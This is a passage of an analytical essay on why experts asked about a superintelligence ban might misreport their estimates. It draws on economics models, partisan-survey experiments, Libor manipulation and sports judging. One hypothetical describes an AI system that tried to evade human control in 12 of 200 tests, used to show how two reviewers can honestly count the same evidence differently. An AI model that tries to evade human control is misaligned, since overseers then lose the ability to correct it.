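Crawford and Sobel assume that the government knows the expert's bias. It is unlikely to know the biases of AI researchers, since even their employers are a poor guide to which side they are on. Suppose ten experts sincerely report 40%, and another ten believe 85% but report 40% to protect the ban. If the government cannot tell the two groups apart, its best estimate of the belief behind each answer is the average, 62.5%. It then dangerously underestimates how worried the ten sincere experts are about superintelligence.

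Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2008), in *A Note on Preference Uncertainty and Communication in Committees*, discuss earlier findings that committee members are more likely to tell the truth when they don't know one another's biases, provided the committee doesn't need to be unanimous. They caution that the decisions are not necessarily better as a result. These findings concern discussion among members, which a survey would lack.

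A more hopeful objection to the cheap-talk model is that most scientists dislike lying. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studies cases between models in which lying carries no penalty and models in which it is impossible. Even a moderate dislike of lying can stop the spiral. Suppose the engineer's discomfort grows with the square of her exaggeration. Once the government subtracts exactly what she adds, its estimate is still ten points below the one she wants, but she stops when another point of exaggeration would trouble her as much as it would help. If she minds a lie of a given size as much as a policy that misses her ideal by the same amount, she exaggerates by ten points. If she minds it half as much, she exaggerates by twenty. In either case, the government can subtract the exaggeration to recover her belief, except near the top of the scale, where she can't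 exaggerate by the full amount.

This works only if the government knows how much each expert dislikes lying. Its correction would also subtract ten points from the answer of a colleague who never lies. It also isn't always clear what counts as a lie. A researcher who could honestly answer such an unusual question with anything from 75% to 90% can choose 75% without feeling dishonest. *Truth and Deception* (2026) examines this problem for language that describes the truth imperfectly. Giving people stronger reasons not to misreport reduces the slant, but it also makes them stick more closely to the official wording where it fits badly, so more of the wording's flaws end up in their answers. In a survey, it would therefore be worth defining "control" precisely before appealing to experts' honesty.

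### Experts with a reputation to keep

Experts' concern for their reputation also slants their answers. Valsecchi describes work by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen on experts who want to look competent once the true answer is known. If the evaluator takes their reports at face value, these experts gain by misreporting, typically by moving towards what the evaluator already believes. At best they can convey the direction of their evidence but not its strength, so here too the evaluator can distinguish only two messages. AI researchers may never see the true answer, in which case colleagues can judge them only by how sensible their estimates sound. That probably tempts them even more to stay near the accepted view.

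Competition can reverse this. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, consider a judge who must choose between an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing. Both care only about being chosen. The judge has some rough information of her own and can rule out answers that contradict it. If both answers are still possible, she leans towards the more extreme one. This removes the quack's advantage from giving safe, moderate answers, and the expert does best by telling the truth.

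A government surveying AI researchers would find it very hard to copy this arrangement. It would need strong enough independent evidence about superintelligence to rule out some answers, and experts who care about being chosen but not about what happens to the ban. Experts can also build reputations over repeated rounds of advice, but only if the government can check each answer before asking for the next.

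### Whether experts with opposed biases help

Consulting experts with opposing biases can help if they all know the truth. Valsecchi describes a model by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan in which two fully informed experts advise a decision-maker one after the other. The decision-maker never learns everything, but always gains from consulting both if one is biased upwards and the other downwards. In a model by Marco Battaglini, fully informed experts can reveal everything, however biased they are, if the question has several dimensions. When he adds independent errors to what each expert observes, they can no longer reveal everything, no matter how many experts take part.

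AI researchers are much closer to the case with errors. If two people who both know the answer contradict each other, at least one of them is lying, and each can expose the other. But one researcher can sincerely put the probability of control at 90% and another at 40%, so their disagreement doesn't show that either is lying. David Austen-Smith's model of two imperfectly informed experts is therefore less encouraging. Valsecchi reports that in this model it made little difference whether the experts' biases were alike or opposed.

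A balanced panel still has some value, because answers are most credible when they go against an expert's known leaning. If a researcher who has long argued for the ban says that control is now at least 90% likely, the government has little reason to discount the answer. The same is true if a company engineer says it is less than 90% likely. But an expert who knows that such answers carry extra weight has a reason to hide which side she is on until the survey is over.

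## Answers that express allegiance or a value judgement

An expert who misreports her view to keep or lift a ban must think her answer could affect the result. In a large survey, a single answer rarely does, so she has little reason to answer strategically. But a false answer also has almost no consequences for her, so she may use it to show which side she is on.

### Why people with no influence may still misreport

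The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky developed this idea to explain elections. Hudelson's *A Note on the Empirical Adequacy of the Expressive Theory of Voting* (1987) quotes their description of voting as "an expressive activity providing an outlet for one's moral sentiments". A single ballot almost never decides a large election, so according to *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (2014), a rational voter would not treat the chance of deciding it as a major reason to vote.

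Suppose an engineer on the panel of 101 would personally gain $100,000 if the government lifted the ban. Her actual estimate is 95%, but she is angry with the AI companies, and reporting 50% would give her satisfaction worth $50. The decision depends on the median, so her report matters only if fifty of the other experts fall on each side of the 90% threshold. If each of them is equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of this is about 8%, and reporting 50% costs her $8,000 on average. If each has a 70% chance of reporting 90% or more, the chance is about 1 in 77,000. The average cost is then $1.30, which is less than the satisfaction is worth to her, so she reports 50%.

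If enough of her colleagues reason the same way, the median falls below 90% and the ban stays, even though they would all have gained from lifting it.

Brennan and Lomasky proposed testing the theory of expressive voting on turnout. The chance of casting the deciding vote rises "multi-billionfold" as a presidential race gets closer, so turnout should vary enormously if people vote to affect the result. Clark and Lee (2018), in *The Brennan–Lomasky Test of Expressive Voting*, consider such differences meaningless, because a minute probability can grow a billionfold and still be minute. An expert panel would be a better test, because an expert's chance of deciding the result can be large enough to matter.

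Robbett and Matthews (2018), in *Partisan bias and expressive voting*, tested the idea more directly. They offered all participants money for correct answers to factual questions about politics. Some earned it if their own answer was right, while others voted in a group and earned it only if a majority voted for the right answer. Democrats' and Republicans' answers differed by about 5 percentage points when participants decided alone and by about 13 when they voted. When information cost money, the voters generally didn't buy it.

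The theory fits the engineer, who weighs $100,000 against her own satisfaction, better than it fits an expert who cares about everyone the decision affects. Suppose an expert thinks that lifting the ban would add five percentage points to the chance that all eight billion people die. That is 400 million deaths on average, so a one in 77,000 chance of preventing them would save about 5,200 lives on average. Someone who took this calculation seriously would be very unlikely to use her answer just to show anger. The experts most worried about superintelligence may therefore be more tempted to answer strategically than expressively, however large the panel is.

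### Telling expressive answers from strategic ones

Strategic answers should change with the decision rule. In a trial survey, the government could tell a random half of the experts that it will use the mean and the other half that it will use the median. An expert who believes 85% and wants to keep the ban would have a reason to exaggerate only in the first group. A colleague who reports 50% out of anger would have no reason to change his answer based on the rule.

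Expressive answers should depend on who will see them. The government could tell some experts that it will publish their answers under their names, and others that nobody will learn who gave which answer. If the angry colleague says 50% for the sake of an audience, his answer should be closer to what he believes when it is anonymous. An expert who cares only about the decision should give the same number either way, because it has the same effect on the decision.

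Neither test is conclusive. An expert may fear her employer's reaction to a published answer, so her answer could also change with the audience. And people can express themselves without an audience. Graham and Huber (2022), in *The Expressive Value of Answering Survey Questions*, let respondents answer additional questions or skip them. Most chose to answer more, especially when they expected questions about party politics, and they appeared to be motivated more by internal reasons than by a desire to be heard. Anonymity would then remove only some expressive answers, and it might even encourage others. Brennan and Lomasky, in a passage that DBx (2019) reproduces in *Quotation of the Day…*, expected votes with almost no consequences for the voter to invite extremes of expression, and thought secrecy might favour the malicious ones.

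### Paying people for correct answers about politics

Most of the evidence on expressive answers comes from American surveys in which supporters of the two parties disagree about facts. Between 1980 and 1988, under the Republican president Ronald Reagan, unemployment fell from 7.1% to 5.5%. In a 1988 survey, over 80% of strong Republicans said it had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. The Democrats may have been misinformed, or they may have known that unemployment had fallen and disliked giving Reagan credit.

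Two teams tested whether respondents believed their false answers by paying for correct ones. Payment should change the answers of respondents who know better, but not of those who are sincerely mistaken. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, offered one group entries in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. In a second experiment they paid for correct answers, and also paid some respondents for answering "don't know". Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008 five questions on matters such as unemployment and the federal debt. They paid some respondents one or two dollars for each correct answer. In 2008 they also showed one group, without offering payment, a message stressing that accurate answers were important.

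| Experiment | Treatment | Gap without treatment | Gap with treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues, first | Prize draw for correct answers | 11.8 | 5.3 |
| Bullock and colleagues, second | Payment for correct answers | 14.5 | 5.8 |
| Bullock and colleagues, second | Payment for correct answers and "don't know" | 14.5 | 2.8 |
| Prior and colleagues, 2004 | $1 per correct answer | 12.9 | 8.1 |
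| Prior and colleagues, 2008 | $2 per correct answer | 9.9 | 3.8 |
| Prior and colleagues, 2008 | Appeal for accuracy | 9.9 | 3.4 |

Bullock and colleagues measured the gap as the distance between the average Democrat's answer and the average Republican's, as a percentage of the answer scale. Prior and colleagues measured it as the percentage of answers that erred in favour of the respondent's party minus the percentage that erred against it. Both teams found that treatment could remove half or more of the gap. The appeal for accuracy worked for Prior and colleagues, but a similar appeal in the first experiment by Bullock and colleagues had no significant effect.

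The 2008 figures come from questions that did not mention the president. For the other half of the respondents, chosen at random, Prior and colleagues mentioned George W. Bush in each question. This cut the effect of payments and appeals by about half, to a level that chance could explain. A survey that mentions the ban in the same sentence as a question about superintelligence might provoke the same reaction.

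Prior and colleagues also found that, without payments or appeals, people who knew more about politics gave more slanted answers. This relationship disappeared when payments or appeals were used. Knowledgeable partisans apparently knew the facts but preferred not to report them. This is a concern for surveys of experts, although across 44 American studies, more educated people were no more prone to expressive answers than others.

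Prior and colleagues note that some partisans may knowingly give wrong answers for expressive reasons, and others because they hope to influence public opinion. Paying respondents for correct answers discourages both, so it cannot separate the two motives.

Schaffner and Luks (2018), in *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, asked a question so easy that sincere error could hardly explain a wrong answer. They showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's in 2017, labelled only A and B, and asked which showed more people. Obama's crowd was plainly larger, but Trump had claimed otherwise. Among Trump voters, 15% chose the wrong photograph, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters and 3% of non-voters. Good Authority's *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration* points out that without the political controversy,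 anyone who looked at the photographs would have seen the answer. Ross and Levy later repeated the experiment and found the same effect, though smaller.

The photographs are probably the clearest evidence that some people knowingly give false answers out of loyalty. But 85% of Trump voters did not choose the wrong photograph, even though their candidate had made it a matter of loyalty.

### How much of the disagreement is insincere

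Malka and Adelman argue in *Expressive Survey Responding* that the payment experiments mostly used questions on which the parties disagreed only mildly. Incentives and appeals have less effect on hotly disputed questions. In *Telling the truth about believing the lies?*, Berinsky (2017) studied Republicans' endorsement of the rumour that Obama is a Muslim, and Democrats' endorsement of a rumour about the government and the 9/11 attacks. None of his methods of encouraging sincere answers reduced the share endorsing either rumour.

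Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar paid for correct answers to five contentious questions, such as whether millions of people had voted illegally in 2016. Without payment, the parties were mostly 30 to 50 points apart. Payment narrowed these gaps by about a third. This suggests that most of the disagreement is genuine, as Dolan (2020) reports in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*. In a second study, on COVID-19, neither 25 cents nor a dollar per correct answer narrowed the gaps. Across the 44 studies, payments, appeals and similar treatments reduced partisan differences by about a quarter on average.

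Forecasts are closer to what a survey on superintelligence would ask for, and the results for them are mixed. After Trump won the 2024 election, Matthew Graham paid some respondents for correct predictions, so they could not look up the answers. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* reports that he found no evidence of expressive answers. Hunt Allcott and colleagues found that payment did not bring Democrats' and Republicans' forecasts of COVID-19 cases closer together, but it greatly narrowed the gap in their forecasts of how many people would approve of Trump's handling of the pandemic.

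Researchers also disagree about why some answers change when respondents are paid. A respondent may have been lying until payment gave her a reason to stop. Or she may have had no ready answer and inferred one on the spot from whatever fitted her loyalties, which researchers call *congenial inference*. In that case, payment makes her think harder. Some respondents may also say what they expect the researchers to consider correct, as Berinsky has warned. The effect of paying for "don't know" is hard to interpret, because an unpaid respondent who guesses along party lines may be giving her honest best guess.

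Congenial inference is especially plausible for AI researchers. Few people have already worked out a probability that superintelligence would stay under control. A researcher who distrusts the AI companies may think first of their failures and arrive at 60%, while a colleague who admires them may think first of their successes and arrive at 90%. Both report what they believe at that moment, so an appeal to honesty would not help. Giving them more time and asking for reasons on both sides might.

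Malka and Adelman also question whether the answers people give for money matter more than their ordinary ones. The loyalty that shapes a survey answer also shapes votes, and people who concede an awkward fact often find another justification for the same political choice. This objection matters if the aim is to predict votes. But a government trying to find out whether superintelligence is safe needs to know what experts believe, even if those experts would vote for the ban regardless.

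All these experiments were run on members of the American public. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on AI researchers' estimates of risk, so the share of expressive answers on an expert panel is unknown. Researchers may feel a stronger duty to answer accurately, but their views on AI may also be a larger part of who they are than a voter's view of the unemployment rate.

### Do AI researchers gain from the risks they state?

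Public estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, often called p(doom), vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists the AI researchers Yann LeCun at 0% and Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at almost 100%. Some people suspect that such large differences reflect interests as well as evidence.

Critics argue that safety researchers' jobs and standing depend on others believing the risk is high. Defenders reply that anyone who wanted wealth or fame would have chosen another career. They add that AI developers have the opposite incentive, since a low estimate of the risk protects their profits and lets them see themselves as building something wonderful. The argument about incentives applies equally to both groups, so it is weak evidence against either. It would also apply to specialists in nuclear war or climate change,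 whose jobs depend on those dangers.

Unlike a stake in the ban, these supposed gains don't depend on whether the ban stays. A researcher who wins a grant or a promotion by stating a high risk benefits from the statement itself, so she would have a reason to exaggerate even if her answer could never change the outcome. Her motive would be selfish, but her answers would change with the audience rather than the decision rule, as expressive answers do.

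The groups could also differ if everyone answered sincerely. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely than others to become safety researchers and less likely to build it. Differences in knowledge may also contribute. Field surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and distinguishes a camp that sees AI as a controllable tool from one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. He found that many of the experts knew little about the core concepts of AI safety, and that those who knew least were also the least concerned. His survey cannot show whether learning about safety makes people worry or whether worried people are more likely to learn about it.

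The people who run a survey can attract the same suspicion. The 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues came from AI Impacts, an organisation with funding from the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as a possible threat to humanity's existence. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes researchers who thought the questions leaned towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part for that reason. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. Grace replied that it was worth knowing whether most researchers consider the risk a concern, and that she had also written about arguments against expecting human extinction.

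Dietterich may have refused because he objected to the method, not to show allegiance, but the effect on the data is similar. If people who dislike a question tend to skip it, the panel figure can shift even if every answer is honest. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, suggested that such surveys attract people keen to make their voices heard.

Employees of AI companies don't always play down the danger of AI. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a "real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond human understanding and control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

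Signing the statement doesn't imply an ulterior motive, such as a wish to look responsible or to slow down competitors, though a cynic could suspect one here too. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He was openly using his signature to send a message, which people can do with complete sincerity.

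The statement would still be a poor substitute for a survey answer because a signature, like a preference for slowing down, does not reveal a probability. Signing could also affect later answers. A signatory who comes to believe that control is 97% likely might hesitate to report this under her own name, because colleagues could read it as a change of sides. But if she reports 70%, the government cannot infer that she did so out of loyalty to the statement, because a sincere worry about losing control may explain both the signature and the number.

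### When an honest answer depends on the stakes

If the government asks experts "Is it safe?" instead of asking for a probability, an expert who believes control is 95% likely must decide whether 95% is enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid such decisions. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so anyone who accepts one must judge the evidence strong enough, and that judgement depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more certainty that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

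The required certainty follows from the two possible mistakes. Let *L* be the harm of calling an unsafe system safe, *B* the harm of calling a safe system unsafe, and *p* the probability that the system is safe. Answering yes causes an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *L*, and answering no causes *p* × *B*. Yes is the better answer when

*p* ≥ *L* / (*L* + *B*).

Two experts who are both 95% certain that the answer to a question is yes can honestly answer it differently. One thinks a wrong yes is nine times as bad as a wrong no, so she needs 90% certainty to say yes, and she says it. The other thinks a wrong yes is 99 times as bad, so he needs 99% certainty and says no.

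The answer can also change when the survey can affect policy. In conversation, where a mistake does little harm, the colleague might call the system safe. Once he learns that his answer could lift the ban, he says no, although he is still 95% confident that the system is safe. A government comparing the two answers might accuse him of responding strategically, when he has only taken the question more seriously. Changing the decision rule is therefore an unreliable test for strategic answers to a yes-or-no question about safety.

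Wishful thinkers believe what they would like to be true. The philosopher Stephen John uses "wishful speaking" for a related fault in what people assert. On a safety panel, it would mean choosing an answer for its effect on others. An expert who demands 99% certainty and one who only wants to protect the ban can both answer no in a single survey, but only the first would switch to yes if the evidence became strong enough.

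Asking for a probability largely removes the problem. Both experts can report 95%, and the government decides whether that is enough. In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave Rudner a similar answer, arguing that scientists should supply probabilities and leave others to act on them. This division of labour also seems better for a democracy, since computer scientists have no special authority over how much risk everyone else should bear.

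Rudner had anticipated the reply. He would say that a scientist who reports 95% must first accept that the probability is 95%, and must decide how much checking that claim deserves. This objection has some force, but less than his original argument, because an unsure expert can report a range, and a small error in a probability usually matters less than a wrong yes or no, except near the 90% line.

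Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that scientists make uncertain choices long before they reach a conclusion, and that the consequences of error can properly influence those choices too. She described studies of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, in which pathologists looking at the same slides of liver tissue disagreed about which showed cancer. A pathologist who is more worried about missing a danger may reasonably classify a doubtful slide as cancer.

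AI researchers face similar choices. Suppose two experts review 200 tests in which an AI system had a chance to evade human control. The system clearly tried to in 12 tests, and its behaviour was ambiguous in another 16. The first expert counts only the clear attempts, or 6% of the tests. The second counts all 28, or 14%, because she is more afraid of missing a danger. If each uses that rate as a crude estimate of the chance of losing control, they report a 94% and an 86% chance of keeping it. Both saw the same evidence and answered honestly, but their answers fall on opposite sides of the government's line because they disagree about which mistake is worse.

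## Evidence that answers change when they have consequences

Nobody appears to have tested how AI researchers' answers change when they are told that the answers will decide a policy. Surveyors could tell a random half of the researchers that a government will act on the result, tell the other half that nobody will, and compare the probabilities the two groups give. But the first message would have to be true, or at least believable, and no government is known to have offered to let a survey decide a policy.

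Two existing experiments have a similar form. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers to imagine working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest model has subjective experience. The researchers rated their support for the project from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). The average was 0.52 in a control group, −0.60 in a version without safeguards and 0.54 in a version with them. Researchers' answers can therefore change a lot with the scenario, but every version was imaginary and no decision depended on the ratings. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* split its participants into four groups, including a control, to test what might influence their opinions. Only 87 of the 111 participants got past that stage, or about 22 per group, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect.

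Sample size would also limit a direct test. If researchers' probabilities have a standard deviation of 25 points, two groups of 160 would have a four-in-five chance of detecting an average shift of about eight points. But the mean of the honest panel of 101 exceeds the 90% threshold by less than one point, so a one-point drop would put it below the threshold. Detecting a shift that small would take roughly 9,800 researchers in each group. An experiment could therefore show that consequences distort answers badly, but could hardly show that the distortion is too small to matter.

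For now the evidence has to come from other fields, in which people gave answers knowing that something depended on them.

### Why a binding vote can be honest about preferences

Environmental economists have probably thought about this problem the longest. Governments want to know how much people would pay for cleaner rivers or the survival of a species. These things have no market price, so economists ask people in surveys. Critics have long objected that answers to hypothetical questions don't reliably show what people would actually pay.

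Richard Carson and Theodore Groves answered the critics in 2007 by arguing that what matters is whether respondents think the survey is *consequential*, meaning that they care about the outcome and believe their answers could influence it. Respondents who think so have a reason to choose an answer as carefully as they would choose a purchase. If the survey has no consequences, every answer serves them equally well, and economic theory doesn't predict which one they will give. Economists infer what people want from what they choose, and in a later commentary, *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, Carson and Groves describe their main purpose as extending this practice to some survey answers.

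A consequential question can still invite false answers, depending on its form. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, list four conditions that together make a yes-or-no vote on a public project incentive-compatible: the voters care about the outcome, the authority can make them pay if the project goes ahead, the vote concerns only that project, and an extra yes vote sometimes makes the project more likely and never less likely.

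The proof takes one line. Let *U*₁ be the value of the project to a voter after she has paid her share, and *U*₀ the value of leaving things as they are. Let *d* be the amount by which her yes vote raises the probability of the project. Voting yes instead of no then changes her expected benefit by

*d* × (*U*₁ − *U*₀).

Since *d* is never negative, a voter cannot hurt herself by voting yes if she prefers the project and no if she doesn't, however the others vote. The argument fails if she is certain that her vote makes no difference, because *d* is then zero and either vote serves her equally well.

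On the panel of 101, a ballot that asks "Should the government lift the ban?" could meet these conditions, with lifting the ban as the project. Suppose the government instead asks "Is the probability of control at least 90%?" but still lifts the ban if enough experts say yes. The formula stays the same, because *U*₁ − *U*₀ still compares lifting the ban with keeping it. The proof that guarantees an honest vote on the policy therefore also shows that any self-interested expert whose preferred policy conflicts with their belief will answer the probability question falsely, just as under the median.

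### A vote on baseball tickets

*Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits* (Carson, Groves and colleagues, 2004) describes a test of the theory at a sports-card show in Tucson, Arizona. The researchers had visitors vote in groups on whether everyone present should pay $10 for a ticket stub from the game in which the baseball player Cal Ripken Jr. broke a world record. If more than half voted yes, everyone paid and got a stub. Some groups voted under this rule, and for others the researchers changed what would happen if a majority voted yes.

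| Result of a yes majority | Voters | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays $10 and gets a stub | 96 | 45.8% |
| 80% chance of this, otherwise nothing | 46 | 41.3% |
| 50% chance of this, otherwise nothing | 52 | 48.1% |
| 20% chance of this, otherwise nothing | 50 | 44.0% |
| Nothing, because the vote is hypothetical | 58 | 60.3% |
| 80% chance of paying $10 for a stub, otherwise a free stub | 55 | 58.2% |
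| 20% chance of paying $10 for a stub, otherwise a free stub | 49 | 71.4% |

The share of yes votes did not detectably change when the chance that the vote counted fell from 100% to 20%, but it rose by about 15 percentage points when the chance fell to zero. This fits the theory, in which the size of *d* doesn't matter as long as it is above zero. If experts behave the same way, a government won't get more candid answers by calling its survey "advisory", because they will still answer as if it counted. Together, the three groups whose vote might not count voted yes 44.6% of the time, almost the same as the group whose vote certainly counted, but the groups were small enough that a true difference of a dozen points could have gone unnoticed.

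In the last two rows, the researchers deliberately broke one of the conditions by letting the vote influence a second outcome, a free stub. If the vote passes, a stub costs $8 on average in the first group and $2 in the second. Someone who values a stub at $5 should vote no in the ordinary vote and yes when the average price is $2. Many people apparently worked this out. The ballot still proposed that everyone contribute $10, so reading the 71.4% as the share willing to pay that much would be badly wrong.

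*Consequentiality*, a later article by Carson, Groves and List (2014), also finds that experimental results match the theory. It casts doubt on the large literature that uses inconsequential questions to judge how people would answer consequential ones. The questions in the 2023 and 2026 surveys of AI researchers are also inconsequential, or nearly so.

A survey on superintelligence would almost certainly violate the one-outcome condition too. The result would affect research budgets, share prices and the rules for existing AI systems as well as the ban. A safety researcher might privately favour lifting the ban but answer no, because a result showing expert concern would bring more money to her field.

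### Do people answer honestly when policymakers are only listening?

Most public surveys are vaguer than the ticket vote about their consequences. The organisers promise to pass the results to policymakers but don't explain what happens next. In Quebec, Vossler and colleagues compared this kind of survey with votes that could have real consequences. Each of 220 participants voted yes or no on twelve proposals to plant rows of trees on farmland, at a personal cost of 10 to 75 Canadian dollars. In three of the four groups, the votes could lead to a real planting that participants would have to pay for, and three plantings went ahead. The fourth group knew only that a government agency would see the results.

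For a typical project, the fourth group's votes implied that people would pay C$59.63 on average, compared with C$45.05 in the real-payment group with the clearest rule. So people who were promised an audience gave answers about a third too high. But 25 of the 55 people in the fourth group thought the authorities would give their choices little weight or none. Without those 25, the researchers could no longer distinguish the fourth group's answers from those of the other groups. Vossler and colleagues conclude that people can be truthful without a binding rule, provided they believe their answers have more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

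This comparison is less reliable than the one between the ticket voters because nobody assigned these beliefs at random. People who trust the authorities to listen may also fill in surveys more carefully. With only 30 respondents left, the test could easily miss a moderate difference.

The Quebec experiment also bears on whether a government should announce its decision rule, and it showed no sign that keeping the rule secret discourages strategic thinking. In one of the real-payment groups, participants knew their votes would count but not how. A quarter of them said they had considered how others might vote, compared with about one in eight in the two groups that knew the rule. The difference between the three groups could be due to chance, and participants said such thoughts had changed only a few of their votes.

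In *Measuring consequentiality*, Mohr, Groothuis and colleagues (2021) asked 737 people in the Appalachian region of the United States about a local tax to pay for cleaner stormwater. Respondents who thought the survey was inconsequential were willing to pay an amount that could not be distinguished from zero, while the others were willing to pay something. In Quebec, by contrast, people who doubted that the survey had consequences had appeared to value the trees more highly than people whose money was at stake. Mohr and colleagues explain that a survey without consequences can draw protest votes from some people and easy agreement from others. They also cite work by Kabaya in which reminding people that a survey mattered for policy raised support, while reminding them about payment lowered it.

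It would therefore be risky to apply a standard correction to the 2023 survey of AI researchers for its lack of consequences. Even the direction of the correction seems to depend on the subject and the respondents.

Tree planting and ticket stubs are fairly uncontroversial subjects, and Vossler and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for a hotly debated topic on which people have entrenched political views or distrust policymakers' aims. Superintelligence is such a topic. These studies also measured preferences rather than beliefs.

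### Libor, a number that experts estimated and traders wanted to move

For decades, lenders and traders around the world linked loans and other contracts to the London Interbank Offered Rate, or Libor. Each working day, a panel of large banks estimated the interest rate they would have to pay to borrow from other banks. The official calculation dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest. Each bank was an expert on its own borrowing costs, but it also had a stake in the result because it held contracts whose value rose or fell with Libor.

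In 2012 Britain's Financial Services Authority fined Barclays £59.5 million. It found that the bank's traders had asked the colleagues who submitted its Libor estimates to nudge them up or down to suit the traders' positions, and that the submitters had taken these requests into account. During the financial crisis Barclays also lowered its estimates because each bank's estimate was public and a high one suggested that other banks considered it a poor risk. Barclays would have had this second motive even if no contract had depended on Libor.

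Trimming did not remove the temptation, because an answer can change the average even when the calculation discards it. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) point this out for sports judges in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, and the arithmetic is the same for banks. Suppose 16 banks submit estimates spaced one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) apart, and the bank with the highest estimate switches to the lowest. The calculation discards that bank's estimate both before and after the switch. But every other estimate moves up one place in the ranking, so the highest of the middle eight drops out, a lower one comes in, and Libor falls by one basis point.

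Even one basis point is worth $250,000 on a $10 billion loan with three months' interest due. Four banks acting together could move the rate by four basis points in this example. If a fifth joined them, one of the false estimates would enter the average, and there would be no limit to how far they could move the rate.

How far manipulation moved Libor is harder to establish, because nobody knows what the banks would have submitted honestly. In 2017, Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam recalculated the rate without trimming and found that a plain average would have been easier to manipulate. Krumer and colleagues note that the banks might have behaved differently if they had faced a plain average. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, a body of market regulators, had already recommended trimming in 2013 because it reduces each participant's incentive to manipulate.

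An expert on superintelligence has no trading position that she can adjust every morning, and she would face the decision once instead of daily. But investigators could at least compare a bank's estimate with what the bank paid when it did borrow, and they had traders' messages, in which the requests were often plain. A government with 101 probabilities and no messages would find strategic answers harder to detect.

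### Judges who favour their own country

In sport, unlike with Libor, researchers can see which judges have a reason to be biased. Krumer and colleagues used 29,383 scores from freeski halfpipe, an Olympic event in which skiers perform tricks in a large channel of snow. Each judge scores a run from 0 to 100, and sometimes a judge and an athlete come from the same country. Until the 2018/19 season, the result was the average of five scores. Since then most panels have had six judges, and the calculation leaves out the highest and lowest scores.

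Before the change, judges scored athletes from their own country 0.365 points higher than the other judges did for the same run. After it, the gap was 0.125 points, which could be chance. Before the change, judges also gave their compatriots the highest score on the panel in about 28% of runs, compared with the 20% expected of an unbiased judge on a panel of five. Under trimming, the figure fell to 19.4% for men and 21.2% for women, compared with an expected 16.7% on a panel of six.

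Krumer and colleagues conclude that trimming made the judges more sincere, but their figures support this only tentatively. The overall fall of 0.240 points is not statistically significant, and the true change could plausibly lie anywhere from a fall of nearly 0.6 points to a slight rise. The advantage showed a statistically significant fall in men's finals, from 0.635 to 0.105 points, but hardly changed in women's finals, from 0.477 to 0.468. The sport also introduced an automatic alert for widely differing scores one season after trimming, so the two effects are hard to separate. The larger panel is a less likely explanation. They show that adding a sixth judge could by itself reduce the measured bias by at most 20%, and the actual fall was 66%.

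These results look more encouraging than the laboratory tests, in which students exaggerated about as much with light trimming as without it. The most likely reason is that judges, unlike the students, have a professional reputation to protect. The official results show each judge's scores and strike out the ones that did not count, so a judge who is regularly an outlier looks careless or biased.

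A government could copy this by publishing the experts' names and marking the reports that it trimmed. But judges watch the same run and should roughly agree, whereas AI researchers can sincerely disagree. An expert who sincerely held an unusual view would have the same reason to move towards the others as one who was exaggerating. The answers would then be closer together, and the government might mistake that for a consensus.

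### What happened when skating judges became anonymous

The economist Eric Zitzewitz found that judges in both figure skating and ski jumping favoured athletes from their own country. In ski jumping, the other judges compensated by marking an athlete a little lower if a compatriot on the panel had marked him too high, whereas in figure skating they appeared to trade votes and judge in blocs. *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) compares the two sports for general readers.

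Career incentives may explain part of the contrast between the two sports. Biased ski-jumping judges were less likely than others to judge at the Olympics, while biased skating judges were more likely to. This fits how the judges were chosen, since ski jumping selected them centrally while skating left the choice to national federations, which had good reason to send loyal judges. Zitzewitz also thought that both sports, especially skating, discarded too many extreme scores, and that this may have encouraged vote trading. When many extreme scores are discarded, one judge has little influence, so a judge who wants to help a compatriot needs other judges to cooperate.

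After vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Olympics, the International Skating Union stopped revealing which judge had given which mark, so that a judge who had promised a vote could no longer prove he had delivered it. This also prevented outsiders from seeing which judges were biased. Zitzewitz found that skaters' advantage from having a compatriot on the panel grew slightly after the reforms. The union changed other parts of the scoring system at the same time, so anonymity may not have caused the increase, but it clearly did not remove the advantage.

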